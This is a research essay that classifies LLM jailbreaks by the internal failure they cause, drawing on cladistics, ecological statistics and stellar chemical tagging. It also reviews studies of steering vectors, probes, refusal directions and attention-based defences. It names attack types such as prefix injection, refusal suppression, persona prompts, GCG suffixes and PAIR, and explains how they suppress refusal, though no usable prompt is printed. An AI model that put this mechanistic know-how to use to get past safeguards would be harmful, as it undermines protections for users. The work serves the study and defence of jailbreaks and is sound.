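Biologists reconstructing ancestry must identify convergence and discount it, whereas researchers studying the causes of jailbreaks look for it. Suppose two attackers who had never seen each other's work wrote prompts with nothing in common, and both prompts kept the model from detecting harm. A classification by internal failure should group the prompts together. The case for doing so is stronger because the attackers worked independently, so copying can't explain the match.

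Ecology may be a better model than systematics here. An ecologist can group plants and algae as primary producers because of what they do, even though they don't form a single branch of the evolutionary tree. Similarly, an engineer who studies flight can reasonably group flying animals together, though this would be a poor group for a systematist.

Some jailbreaks do descend from others, because people copy templates, edit them and pass them on, much as scribes copied manuscripts. Fraix-Burnet and colleagues note that scholars already use cladistics to study ancient books, and a similar analysis could probably reconstruct how popular jailbreak templates spread. But jailbreaks with a common ancestor may not exploit the same mechanism. A copy can lose the part that made the original work, as the neutral-greeting version of prefix injection did, and still count as a descendant. A descendant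 could also gain a new component and work for a different reason from its ancestor.

The history of jailbreaks also doesn't form a neat tree. Cladistics assumes that diversity comes from lineages splitting. Biologists already have trouble applying this to hybrids and to bacteria that exchange genes, and jailbreaks mix routinely. WildTeaming found about six tactics per prompt, and each could have come from a different source. A clustering algorithm will still produce a tree, because it produces one from any set of distances. That tree shows which texts are similar at which scale, but its branches don't represent lines of descent.

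The congruence test still applies without reference to ancestry. Under this test, characteristics that weren't used to build a group should agree with it. If an analyst groups attacks by wording, the attacks in each group should also share something else, such as an internal signature, a pattern of success across models, or a similar response when the analyst removes a component.

The extra characteristics have to be independent of the first ones, which is hard to achieve because a model computes its activations from the text. Similar prompts therefore tend to have similar activations, especially in the early layers. A measurement of activations that partly tracks phrasing, as the probes in *False Sense of Security* did, will match text clusters for that reason alone. Comparing harmful and benign requests inside the same wrapper reduces this problem.

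Cladists have faced a related charge of circular reasoning, that they use an assumed tree to decide which similarities are homologous and then count those similarities as evidence for the tree. A jailbreak researcher could make the same mistake by trying several layers and readings, keeping the one that best separates the text families, and presenting the separation as confirmation. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the layer and reading first, or by choosing them on one set of attacks and testing them on another.

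### A standard that needs no ancestry

Congruence can test whether a group is real, but it doesn't explain what makes the group real if descent does not. The philosopher Richard Boyd offered an answer in his account of natural kinds, which are categories that reflect divisions in the world and not just a classifier's convenience. For Boyd, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. No single property is essential, and a member can lack some of them.

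Influenza is an easy example. Patients tend to have fever, cough and aching muscles, but some never develop a fever, and many people with a fever don't have influenza. The category is still useful because an infection explains why the symptoms tend to occur together. A doctor who sees some of them can therefore predict others, and can expect a drug that acts on the virus to help patients whose symptoms differ.

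For jailbreaks, the properties might include a weak harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction, success against certain models, failure after a certain change in training, and dependence on a specific part of the prompt. A family of attacks would be a natural kind in Boyd's sense if these properties tended to occur together and one internal failure explained why, even if the attacks differed completely in wording and origin.

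This standard is stricter than agreement between two measurements. Attacks by the same author might share a writing style, a favourite topic and, because the author practised on one model, a high success rate against it. Authorship would explain why these properties occur together, but a developer who wanted to fix a weakness would learn little from the group. So researchers also have to specify the kind of mechanism they are looking for, which for a claim about internal failure has to be something in the model's processing.

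Boyd's account also allows for vague boundaries, which suits attacks that combine techniques. A prompt might have most of the properties of two families because it triggers both failures. Since the internal failure can differ between models, properties that occur together in Llama might not do so in Qwen. Such a cluster would still be a real kind, but only for one model or a group of similar models.

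Iyer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their 507 categories are natural kinds. Boyd's account suggests that such a claim would require a category to predict properties that nobody used to define it, and an experiment on the proposed mechanism to change those properties together.

### A worked example with eight attacks

An invented example shows how to measure congruence and how the measures can disagree. An analyst clusters eight attacks, A to H, by their text and gets this tree:

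(((A,B),(C,D)),((E,F),(G,H)))

The innermost brackets pair attacks with almost the same wording (A with B, C with D, E with F, and G with H). The next level up has two families, A to D and E to H. The analyst then measures an internal trait, such as a harmfulness reading that falls to the benign level. Only A, B, E and F have the trait.

#### Counting changes on the tree

The first step is to count how many times the trait must appear or disappear along the branches to produce this pattern. If the starting point lacks the trait, it must appear twice, once on the branch to A and B and once on the branch to E and F. No other account of this tree needs fewer changes.

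The consistency index compares this count with the fewest changes the trait could need on any tree. Here the minimum is one change, on a tree that puts A, B, E and F on one branch.

consistency index = fewest possible changes ÷ changes on this tree = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

The index is 1 when the trait fits the tree perfectly and falls with each extra change in the trait that the tree requires. Its weakness is that it doesn't account for how badly the trait could have fitted, so a trait found in only one attack scores 1 on any tree, even though it provides no evidence for grouping attacks.

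The retention index corrects for this by also using the worst case. With four attacks that have the trait and four that don't, the worst case is four changes, which happens when only one attack in each pair of near-copies has the trait.

retention index = (worst case − changes on this tree) ÷ (worst case − fewest possible changes) = (4 − 2) ÷ (4 − 1) = 0.67

The trait needs only one of the three possible extra changes, so the text and internals seem to agree fairly well.

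#### Comparing with chance

A permutation test measures how often the trait would fit the tree equally well by chance. The analyst keeps the tree fixed, assigns the trait to four attacks at random, and counts the changes. With eight attacks, there are only 70 ways to choose four, so the analyst can check them all.

| Changes needed | Ways to place the trait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 48 |
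| 4 | 16 |

Six of the 70 placements need two changes or fewer, so a trait unrelated to the tree would fit at least this well with probability *p* = 6 ÷ 70 = 0.086. Because this calculation assumes the trait is unrelated to the tree, *p* isn't the probability that it is unrelated.

The result isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test has little power with so few attacks. Only a perfect fit, with all four instances of the trait in one family, would pass, at *p* = 2 ÷ 70 = 0.029. The analyst should also choose the trait before running the test, because someone who tried ten independent traits with no connection to the tree would have about a 59% chance of finding at least one that fits as well as this one.

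#### Comparing the families directly

The adjusted Rand index ignores the tree and compares two ways of dividing the same items into groups. Here the first division is the two text families, and the second is the attacks with the trait and those without it. The index looks at every pair of attacks and counts how often both divisions put the pair together:

adjusted Rand index = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) ÷ (maximum − number expected by chance)

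Eight attacks make 28 pairs. The text and trait divisions each have two families of four, and each family contains six pairs, so each division puts 12 pairs together. Only four pairs are together in both: A and B, C and D, E and F, and G and H. On average, 12 × 12 ÷ 28 = 5.14 such pairs would be expected by chance. The maximum in the formula is the average of the two divisions' totals, which is 12.

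adjusted Rand index = (4 − 5.14) ÷ (12 − 5.14) = −0.17

A score of 1 means that the divisions are identical, and 0 is the average for random groupings of the same sizes. The negative score means that the families agree with the trait slightly less than random groups would. This isn't surprising, because the trait divides each family in half.

The retention index of 0.67 and the Rand index of −0.17 describe the same data. The difference comes from the near-copies. If the analyst compares the trait with the four pairs instead of the two families, the adjusted Rand index rises to 0.36:

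adjusted Rand index = (4 − 1.71) ÷ (8 − 1.71) = 0.36

It stays below 1 because the trait groups A and B with E and F, whereas the text clusters separate the two pairs. But the two attacks within each pair always match.

The permutation test detected the same pattern. The six placements that fit at least as well as the observed one are exactly those in which every pair of near-copies matches. In two of them the trait also fills one whole family, and in the other four it is split across both. The test therefore gives some evidence that near-copies behave alike, but none that members of the same family do.

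#### Removing the near-copies

Near-copies also make the sample look larger than it is. If B is A with a few words changed, finding the trait in B as well as A adds little evidence. The analyst can check how much this matters by keeping one attack from each pair, say A, C, E and G. Of these, only A and E have the trait.

The tree still needs two changes, and the consistency index is still 0.5. But two changes is now the maximum possible, so the retention index falls to zero. All six ways of assigning the trait to two of the four attacks need two changes or fewer, so *p* equals 1. All the apparent agreement between the text tree and the trait therefore came from the near-copies.

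Judging by the data, a fix that works against A might also work against B, which is a near-copy, and perhaps against E and F, which look different but share the internal trait. Clustering the attacks by text would not reveal the possible link to E and F. A developer who had seen only the first result might expect the fix to work against C, because A and C are in the same family and the family tree fits the trait fairly well.

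Even so, the trait doesn't prove that A and E fail in the same way, since one reading covers only a small part of what the model computes. The other four attacks, C, D, G and H, are an even weaker group because they share only the lack of the trait, and each could succeed for a different reason. The adjusted Rand index treats the two groups as equally meaningful, so an analyst who knows more about how those four attacks work should divide them accordingly.

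### Comparing distances instead of groups

Harmfulness and refusal readings vary by degree, so reducing them to a yes-or-no trait discards information. Clusters also discard information, because their boundaries depend on a threshold. The Mantel test, which the biostatistician Nathan Mantel published in 1967, avoids both problems by comparing distances. Ecologists use it, for example, to test whether species that live further apart also differ more genetically.

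For jailbreaks, the analyst makes two tables of the distances between each pair of attack types. The first compares their texts, using a measure such as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and the second compares their internal signatures. The analyst calculates the correlation between the two tables. A high correlation means that attacks with similar wording also tend to have similar signatures.

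An ordinary significance test would exaggerate the evidence because it treats the pairs as independent. Twenty attack types make 190 pairs, but each type is in 19 of them, so one unusual type could affect a tenth of the data. The Mantel test instead shuffles the attack types in one table many times, moving each row together with its matching column, and recalculates the correlation after each shuffle. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which the correlation is at least as high as the original.

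In the eight-attack example, the text distance could be 1 between near-copies, 2 between other members of a family and 3 between families. The internal distance could be 0 if two attacks match on the trait and 1 if they don't. The correlation between the two distances is then only 0.11. Of the 70 possible placements of the trait, 38 give a correlation at least that high, so *p* = 0.54.

The Mantel test misses the pattern among the near-copies because they make up only four of the 28 pairs. The eight other pairs within families all differ on the trait, while the 16 pairs between families are evenly split. A single correlation averages over these opposing patterns. A plot of internal distance against text distance would show them and is worth making before relying on the correlation.

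#### Controlling for topic

Topic can produce a correlation even if technique has no effect, because it influences both the text distances and the internal readings.

The best solution is again to apply every attack type to the same requests. The analyst measures the distance between two attack types separately for each request, then averages those distances across requests.

This isn't possible with prompts that other people wrote and that can't be separated from their requests. In that case, the analyst can make a third table of distances between topics and use a partial Mantel test, which estimates how strongly text and internal distances are related once topic has been taken into account:

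partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₃) ÷ √((1 − *r*₁₃²) × (1 − *r*₂₃²))

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between text and internal distances, *r*₁₃ between text and topic distances, and *r*₂₃ between internal and topic distances. If these were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.14, so topic would account for most of the original 0.5.

Correcting for topic with a crude measure, such as eleven broad types of harm, leaves differences within each type uncorrected. Another option is to shuffle attacks only within the same topic, so that each shuffled table keeps the original relationship between topic and internal readings. This makes fewer assumptions but needs several attacks per topic.

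In ecology, both versions of the Mantel test can also give *p*-values that are too low when nearby sites resemble each other. Copied templates could plausibly cause the same problem, because they form tight groups in both tables and random shuffling breaks those groups up. The shuffled tables would then poorly represent what chance could produce. Keeping only one prompt from each set of near-copies is a simple precaution.

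Even a convincing correlation wouldn't show that text families share a cause, since a model computes its activations from the text. If the internal measurements were reliable, a correlation near zero would suggest that wording is a poor guide to the signature. Pairs of attacks that depart from the overall trend are often the best to study further, particularly those with very different texts and nearly identical signatures.

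### Tree methods on stars, with known answers

Researchers have already used tree methods outside biology, and in at least one case they could check the results against independently known groups. *A phylogenetic approach to chemical tagging* (Blanco-Cuaresma and Fraix-Burnet, 2018) applied these methods to open clusters, groups of stars that formed together from the same cloud of gas. Most such clusters eventually disperse, but their stars started with a similar chemical composition, so astronomers hope to use chemistry to work out which scattered stars formed together.

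To test the idea, Blanco-Cuaresma and Fraix-Burnet took stars whose clusters were known, grouped them by chemistry alone, and compared the groups with the real clusters. They built trees using maximum parsimony, which searches for the tree that needs the least total change in the measured characteristics, and neighbour-joining, which uses the distances between pairs of stars. They also tried k-means clustering.

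The first tree used 25 chemical elements and 207 stars from 34 clusters, with the Sun as the reference for every measurement. It separated small stars (dwarfs) from red giants perfectly, regardless of cluster. A star's surface chemistry changes as it ages, and the models astronomers use to measure it have different errors for dwarfs and giants. These differences were larger than the ones between clusters.

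Blanco-Cuaresma and Fraix-Burnet then measured dwarfs relative to a dwarf in the cluster M67, and giants relative to a giant in the same cluster. This removed much of the unwanted difference, and the tree matched the real clusters better. Using eight elements instead of 29 improved the tree further.

For the four largest clusters, they reported recall, which is the share of a cluster's stars that ended up in the same group:

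| Method | Reference and elements | M67 | NGC 6705 | IC 4651 | NGC 2632 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum parsimony | Sun, 25 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Maximum parsimony | M67, 29 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Maximum parsimony | M67, 8 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Neighbour-joining | M67, 8 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| K-means | M67, 8 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

As with the dwarfs and giants, clustering jailbreaks can produce a clean division that has nothing to do with the question. Prompt length, language or topic could easily dominate the clusters. A similar remedy is to compare each jailbroken request with a benign request in the same wrapper, which cancels out what the two have in common, as comparing giants with a giant does.

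The choice of eight elements is less reassuring, because Blanco-Cuaresma and Fraix-Burnet found them partly by trial and error and reported results on the same stars they used for the search. They also found a set of nine elements that worked nearly as well, and they had no theory that would have picked out either set in advance. Part of the improvement from 29 elements to eight may therefore be specific to this sample. They suggest that the eight elements may be something like the DNA of stars, and they call for tests on larger samples. A jailbreak researcher who searches for the layers and readings that best recover known families would likewise need to test that choice on new attacks.

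The comparison with k-means is also less decisive than it appears in the table. Blanco-Cuaresma and Fraix-Burnet argue that k-means forms compact, roughly spherical groups, whereas stars from one cluster spread out along elongated tracks because stars of different mass evolve differently. That is a good reason to expect k-means to perform poorly, but they also set it to find 30 groups, after most of their statistical tests had favoured either 2 or 30. Making many small groups tends to divide the largest clusters, which lowers recall. For the trees, they drew the group boundaries by eye, without using the real memberships, and deliberately kept the groups large, which favours recall.

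K-means did better on precision, the share of a group's stars that come from the same cluster. It split most of NGC 6705 into two groups of seven, neither of which contained stars from any other cluster. Precision may matter more than recall when grouping jailbreaks, because merging two families could make a developer think a defence covers attacks it doesn't, while splitting a real family would lead researchers to do some unnecessary tests.

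None of the methods recovered IC 4651, because they kept mixing its stars with those of M67. The two clusters apparently formed from different clouds with very similar chemistry. Blanco-Cuaresma and Fraix-Burnet point out that the mixing is a problem for someone who wants to know where a star formed, but probably not for someone studying the chemical history of the galaxy. Independently written jailbreaks that exploit the same failure would also be mixed together, which would be the right result for a classification by mechanism.

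The astronomers could recognize these successes and failures because they knew which cluster each star belonged to. Jailbreak researchers have no such list of true families, but they could make a small one. They would take an attack whose working component they had identified by experiment, then write some variants that keep the component and others that remove it. If a method can't separate those two sets in the model used in that experiment, it is unlikely to find the right boundaries among attacks that nobody understands yet.

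## Testing groups by intervention: do probes, steering and defences carry over

If two attack types succeed for the same reason, whatever detects or blocks one should also work on the other. Researchers can test this by training a probe, building a steering vector or fitting a defence on one attack type, then trying it on others.

Carry-over alone doesn't support a family, because a blunt enough defence stops everything. A model that refuses every request blocks all jailbreaks. The carry-over also has to be stronger inside the family than outside it:

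family advantage = share blocked in other attacks of the same family − share blocked in attacks of other families

A family defined by text would pass a kind of congruence test if its advantage were well above zero. An advantage near zero is harder to interpret, because the family may be wrong or the intervention may act on something that all successful attacks share.

### Steering vectors that block almost every attack

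The 2024 study by Ball and colleagues covered 25 attack types, 352 harmful requests and four models. The version published in 2026 adds one attack type and three Llama models. For each attack type, the researchers ran the same requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the change in activations at the end of the instruction:

jailbreak vector = mean of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

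Ball and colleagues built each vector from 282 requests, using a layer near the middle of the model. In the four original models, they built vectors only for the 12 to 14 attack types that worked often enough. They then took 20 successful prompts of each type that they hadn't used to build that type's vector, subtracted a vector at every token, and counted how many prompts still succeeded. Without steering, the success rate was 100%, because they had chosen only successful prompts.

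Subtracting the vector for one jailbreak type blocked nearly all attacks of nearly all types. Outside the Llama models, the least effective vector left 13.85% of attacks successful on average, whereas a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% successful. The vector built from GCG's gibberish suffixes blocked every attack in the three models where the researchers tried it. Some vectors worked poorly against particular types. In MPT 7B, for example, a vector from prompts that ask for a Wikipedia article left 11 of 20 prompts from a writing-style attack successful. The Llama models resist most jailbreaks, so the researchers could build only two or three vectors for each, and the least effective left 17.78% of attacks successful.

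Some of these numbers overstate how well the random or jailbreak vectors work. A random vector sometimes blocks an attack only by ruining the output, and in one case the model produced nothing but a line break. The jailbreak vectors also do damage, lowering scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna models and MPT. The drop was 16 points for Qwen1.5 14B, the model in which they blocked the most attacks. MMLU doesn't measure whether a steered model would also refuse harmless requests.

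#### Own type, related types and other types

In the pairwise results for the four original models, 3 of 1,040 attempts (0.3%) still succeeded when the vector came from the prompt's own attack type, compared with 343 of 12,520 (2.7%) when it came from another type. The vectors therefore work slightly better on their own type, but they block almost every attempt in both cases, which leaves little room for an advantage within a family to appear.

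Groups based on meaning run into the same problem. The 2024 version plotted the activation changes using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Prompts of the same attack type formed a cluster. In the two Vicuna models, some related types also lay close together:

- refusal suppression and a restriction on writing style
- the AIM persona and prefix injection
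- a set of poem-writing tasks and a prompt that buries the request among distractions.

Ball and colleagues noted that sorting the prompts by meaning would produce much the same groups. The pattern was weaker in Qwen and MPT, and the 2026 version omits this analysis.

If each of the three pairs had its own cause, an attack type's vector should block its partner better than it blocks other types. In the Vicuna models, 2 of 240 attempts (0.8%) succeeded despite the partner's vector, compared with 168 of 6,000 (2.8%) for all other combinations of different types. This difference fits the text groups, but 98 of the 168 successes came with two weak vectors, from the Wikipedia and distraction attacks. The totals also include the same prompts many times, so the evidence for the groups is slight.

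The activations cluster by meaning, yet the steering vectors work mostly regardless of cluster. This is possible because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average before finding directions, so the plot leaves out any change that all the attacks share. Steering can still work through that shared change.

#### Similarity between vectors

All the jailbreak vectors point in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. As a check, Ball and colleagues made one vector from Italian translations of the requests and another from happy and sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other.

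However, translating a request adds no instructions, while most of the jailbreaks surround it with extra text, so some of the similarity might come from the presence of that text. The dataset already included better controls, such as prefix injection with a neutral greeting, refusal suppression with its rules inverted, and a version of the distraction attack that cancels the distraction. In Vicuna 13B, these variants succeeded on 5% to 8% of requests, and the originals on 66% to 84%. If vectors from the failed variants also blocked the working attacks, wording would be a better explanation than mechanism.

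Ball and colleagues also examined whether the attacks share a mechanism, a drop in the harmfulness reading, but attacks that lowered it more didn't necessarily succeed more often. The poem and distraction attacks tended to lower it most, yet in Vicuna 13B the poem attack succeeded on 33% of requests and the AIM persona on 97%. Perhaps the reading only has to fall below some threshold. The researchers also suggest that instruction-following may override refusal even when the reading is fairly high.

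### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) used probes in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their 10,800 prompts consist of 300 harmful requests and 35 versions of each, one per attack method.

The researchers gave the prompts to five open models and had an automated grader label which answers were harmful. Then they trained probes to predict an attack's success from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In one test, the probes' training data included every attack method. In another, the researchers held out one of the most successful methods and tested the probes on that method alone.

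| Model | Overall attack success rate | Probe accuracy, known methods | Mean probe accuracy, held-out method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | 79–81% | 41–51% |

The ranges cover three kinds of probe, one linear and two based on small neural networks. In every model except Ministral, accuracy on held-out methods was often not much better than chance. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit distinct features of the prompt's internal representation. They acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

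#### Other reasons a probe might fail

The probes may have had too few successful attacks to learn from. The researchers balanced successes against failures, which left about 5,700 prompts for Ministral but only about 1,000 for Llama 3.2. Ministral may be the exception partly because it provided more examples. According to the paper, it also had no explicit safety fine-tuning, so it may have been easier to attack. Data size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen had about 2,500 prompts, more than either Llama model, yet its probes did worst on held-out methods.

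Accuracy is also a poor measure here. The held-out tests appear to use all 300 requests for each method, and the most successful method against Llama 3.2 worked on only 14% of requests. A probe that always predicted failure would then be right at least 86% of the time on any single method, and one that always predicted success at most 14% of the time. An unfamiliar format could shift a probe's scores towards predicting success and produce very low accuracy, even if successful prompts still scored higher than failed ones. Measuring how well the probe ranks prompts would show whether it can still separate the two.

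Finally, the probes may have learned to recognize attack styles. Suppose half the methods succeed on 90% of requests and the other half on 10%. A probe could then be 90% accurate by identifying the method, without detecting anything about why particular prompts succeed. Recognizing those methods would not help it predict whether a new one works. Researchers could check for this by testing whether a probe separates successes from failures within a single method, where the style is constant.

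If text similarity predicts whether probes carry over, they should do better on a held-out method when the training data include a similarly worded one. For example, the dataset includes both prefix injection and a neutral-greeting version of it. But the published chart labels held-out methods only by number, so readers can't make this comparison.

#### The same probes used for steering

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models. They shifted each model's activations towards what a probe associated with success or failure while the model answered 100 plain harmful requests from another source. Without steering, the models complied with 21% of the requests. With the most effective kind of probe, steering towards success raised this to 41% and steering towards failure lowered it to about 5%.

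The training data included plain requests, so this wasn't a test on an unfamiliar attack. Still, the probes must have captured something that influences refusal in general, even though their predictions often failed on new methods.

### How different attacks can meet at refusal

The results fit together if attacks first disrupt different parts of the model's processing but all end by suppressing refusal. A steering vector that restores refusal would then block every attack, while a probe trained on the early disruption from some attacks would fail on attacks that disrupt other parts.

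The refusal direction is an obvious candidate for this common last step. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* identifies one in each of 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it is enough to stop refusal, so an attack that suppresses it by any means has a good chance of succeeding.

The paper also examines how one adversarial suffix suppresses this direction in Qwen 1.8B. The researchers ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal reading stayed high with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one. The eight attention heads that contribute most to refusal normally attend to the harmful instruction, but their attention moved to the adversarial suffix when it was added. A persona prompt could suppress the same direction without redirecting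 those heads. This analysis covers a single suffix in one small model, so other suffixes may work differently.

#### Why a jailbreak vector can block unrelated attacks

A little algebra shows why carry-over between attacks is weak evidence of a shared cause. Split a jailbreak vector *v* into two parts:

*v* = −*c* · *r* + *u*

Here *r* is the refusal direction, *c* is how far the attack lowers refusal, and *u* is everything else the attack changes. Subtracting the vector from an activation *h* gives:

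*h* − *v* = *h* + *c* · *r* − *u*

If the attack lowers refusal, *c* is positive, so subtracting its vector adds refusal back. Subtracting one attack's vector could therefore block another attack, and vice versa, even if their values of *u* were unrelated.

Ball and colleagues partly tested this explanation by removing the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeating the steering experiment. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

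| Model | Random vector | Full jailbreak vectors | Without the harmfulness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.2% | 14.1% | 35.4% |

The table omits Llama 3 8B because its published average repeats the Llama 3.2 figure, apparently by mistake. In five of the six models listed, removing this one direction eliminated between about half and three-quarters of the vectors' advantage over a random vector. In MPT it made almost no difference, so its vectors must block attacks in some other way.

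The direction Ball and colleagues removed may be partly a refusal direction. According to the 2024 version of their paper, it came from activations at the tag that marks the end of the instruction, which they acknowledge are closely related to refusal. They validated the direction by showing that adding it made the models refuse harmless questions, but a refusal direction would do that too. The results therefore support a common component in most of these models, but they don't show whether it is recognition of harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

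Removing the direction reduced the similarity between the jailbreak vectors by only a small fraction. Most of that similarity therefore comes from something other than what lets the vectors block attacks, at least in the models where blocking got much worse. Researchers who use cosine similarity between such vectors as evidence of a shared mechanism may largely be measuring something else.

The effect of steering also depended on the layer. In Qwen1.5 14B, vectors applied at layer 4 left 63% to 74% of attacks successful, barely better than the 77% for a random vector. At layers 15 and 25, they left between 0.4% and 28%. This would make sense if attacks look different in early layers and more alike in later ones. However, steering tends to work best in the middle layers for many other concepts too.

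Refusal may also have more than one last step. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate was 79.9% without the model's default system prompt but only 22.6% with it. With that prompt, the model can evidently avoid giving harmful answers without this direction.

#### Separating a shared cause from a shared last step

The most useful control is a vector built from plain harmful and harmless requests, without any jailbreaks. If it blocks attacks as well as the jailbreak vectors do, then the fact that one attack's vector also blocks other attacks shows only that they all end up suppressing refusal. Ball and colleagues had a suitable vector, their harmfulness direction, but didn't include it when they compared how well vectors block jailbreaks.

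Researchers should also test steering weak enough that about half the attacks succeed, so that differences between families can appear. They should steer harmless requests inside the same wrappers as well, since a vector that makes the model refuse those too is probably just forcing refusal.

| Test | Expected if a family shares an earlier cause | Expected if attacks share only the last step |
|---|---|---|
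| Steer with a vector from plain requests | It blocks the family less well than a vector from another member does | It blocks the family about as well |
| Remove the harmfulness and refusal directions from the jailbreak vectors | They still block members of their own family better than other attacks | They show no family advantage |
| Reverse one attack's early effect, such as a suffix's effect on attention | Refusal also returns for the rest of the family | Refusal returns only for that attack |

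The third test gives the most direct evidence about causes, but researchers first have to know what one attack does inside the model. The second is easier, and the steering experiments without the harmfulness direction come close to it. Without that direction, steering no longer blocks nearly every attack, so pairwise results could show whether a vector works better against attacks from its own family. In Qwen, for example, between 3% and 85% of attacks survived, depending on which attack type supplied the vector. However, the published results give only an average for each vector.

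### Defences trained on one kind of attack

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, ran a training experiment with an equivalent of the plain-request control. Their defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken 20% of its attention heads while the model reads a prompt. They trained separate versions, each on 15 benign prompts and 15 harmful ones, which were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks or GCG attacks. They then tested each version in five models on nine sets of 235 prompts, one of plain requests and eight of jailbreaks.

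The version trained only on plain requests rejected 96.4% of the test prompts, almost the same as a version trained on a mixture of all three kinds (96.6%). This is a large improvement for some models, such as OpenChat 3.5, which rejected only 43.2% without a defence. The defended models still answered 98.5% of ordinary benign prompts. So a defence can carry over to eight kinds of jailbreak without being trained on any of them. Training on a jailbreak has to beat that baseline before its carry-over is evidence of a shared cause.

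The rejection rates below are averages of the detailed results for the five models. The first column covers five attacks other than GCG that also use gradients to search for adversarial text.

| Harmful training prompts | Five other gradient-based attacks | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 97.0% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| GCG attacks | 98.3% | 92.3% | 93.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.9% |

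Dividing attacks into machine-optimized text and readable prompts predicts some of these results. Compared with training on plain requests, training on GCG helped slightly against the other gradient-based attacks but did slightly worse against PAIR and human-written jailbreaks. Training on human-written jailbreaks helped a lot against PAIR, which also produces readable prompts. About 1.5% of PAIR prompts got past this version of the defence, compared with 7.7% for the version trained on GCG.

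But the division does not hold in the other direction, because training on human-written jailbreaks worked almost as well against gradient-based attacks as training on GCG did. Perhaps the human-written prompts were more varied, or perhaps they made the models more cautious in general. The second explanation has some support, because models trained on human-written prompts answered 97.0% of benign prompts, compared with 98.0% after GCG training. With only 15 harmful training prompts, though, a difference that small could also come from the choice of prompts.

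Tests of whether a defence carries over need to include benign prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning on 30 prompts in the same study, Llama 3.1 rejected 98.7% of the harmful test prompts but answered only 4.4% of the benign ones.

Such carry-over has limits, since refusal training in the HARC experiments failed against CodeAttack.

#### When better coverage of one family hurts another

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AUROC* that improving a detector's coverage of one jailbreak family can reduce its coverage of others. They used twelve jailbreak families to test four detectors that rely on a model's internals. Some detectors score a new prompt by comparing it with a bank of reference prompts already labelled harmful or benign. The finding comes from an experiment that kept the bank the same size but replaced some of the harmful references with prompts shaped like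 one suffix attack, or with control prompts.

This gives reason to doubt that a detector's average performance holds for every attack family. It doesn't show that the families have different causes, because a detector that compares prompts with references may respond to the prompts' surface form, just as a probe may respond to style.

Tehabsim and colleagues also found that a detector sometimes ranked a family's prompts well above benign ones overall but caught few of them at the threshold in use. The probes that failed on held-out methods may have had the same problem. Thresholds didn't transfer well either. On Llama 2, one detector set to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless prompts flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

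One of the twelve families had a more basic flaw, because its prompts all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes. A detector could have appeared to recognize the attack when it was only picking up the repeated request. The researchers built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

#### Training on skills instead of families

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) uses smaller units than attack families. It breaks attacks into "skills" derived from their text, on the theory that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques. Training models on varied combinations of these skills made the models more resistant to attacks not included in training.

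Text can therefore help researchers choose training data. But the skills may not correspond to separate weaknesses, since training on more varied prompts could also strengthen the common last step. To test this, researchers could leave one skill out of training and check whether the model loses more protection against attacks that depend on that skill than against other attacks. They could also train a model only on plain harmful requests to measure how much protection it gains without learning the skills.

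## Building and using a classification from model internals

A classification built from model internals first groups attacks by what happens in the model, then compares those groups with the wording of the prompts. Each study below covers only some of the steps this requires.

### The procedure

1. Choose at least two models and several attacks from each text family, apply every attack to the same requests, and keep the prompts that succeed. Some attack types will drop out here because the model resists them. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried 16 prompts on Llama-2-7B that used direct techniques such as personas and prefix injection. All 16 failed, so none of those techniques could have a signature in that model.
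2. Compute a signature for each attack type in each model, with readings from the end of the request, just before the reply, and during it. Rescale every reading so that 0 is the model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for plain harmful ones:

   rescaled reading = (jailbreak − harmless) ÷ (plain harmful − harmless)

3. Group the signatures separately for each model. Check individual prompts as well as averages, because prompts of one attack type may fail in different ways. Repeat the grouping on different subsets of requests, and leave an attack ungrouped if it resembles no other.
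4. Name each group by the step that fails. For example, the model may not register the harm, may register it without refusing, or may start to refuse and then answer. The name is a hypothesis until an intervention on that step restores refusal without also making the model refuse harmless requests in the same wrapper.
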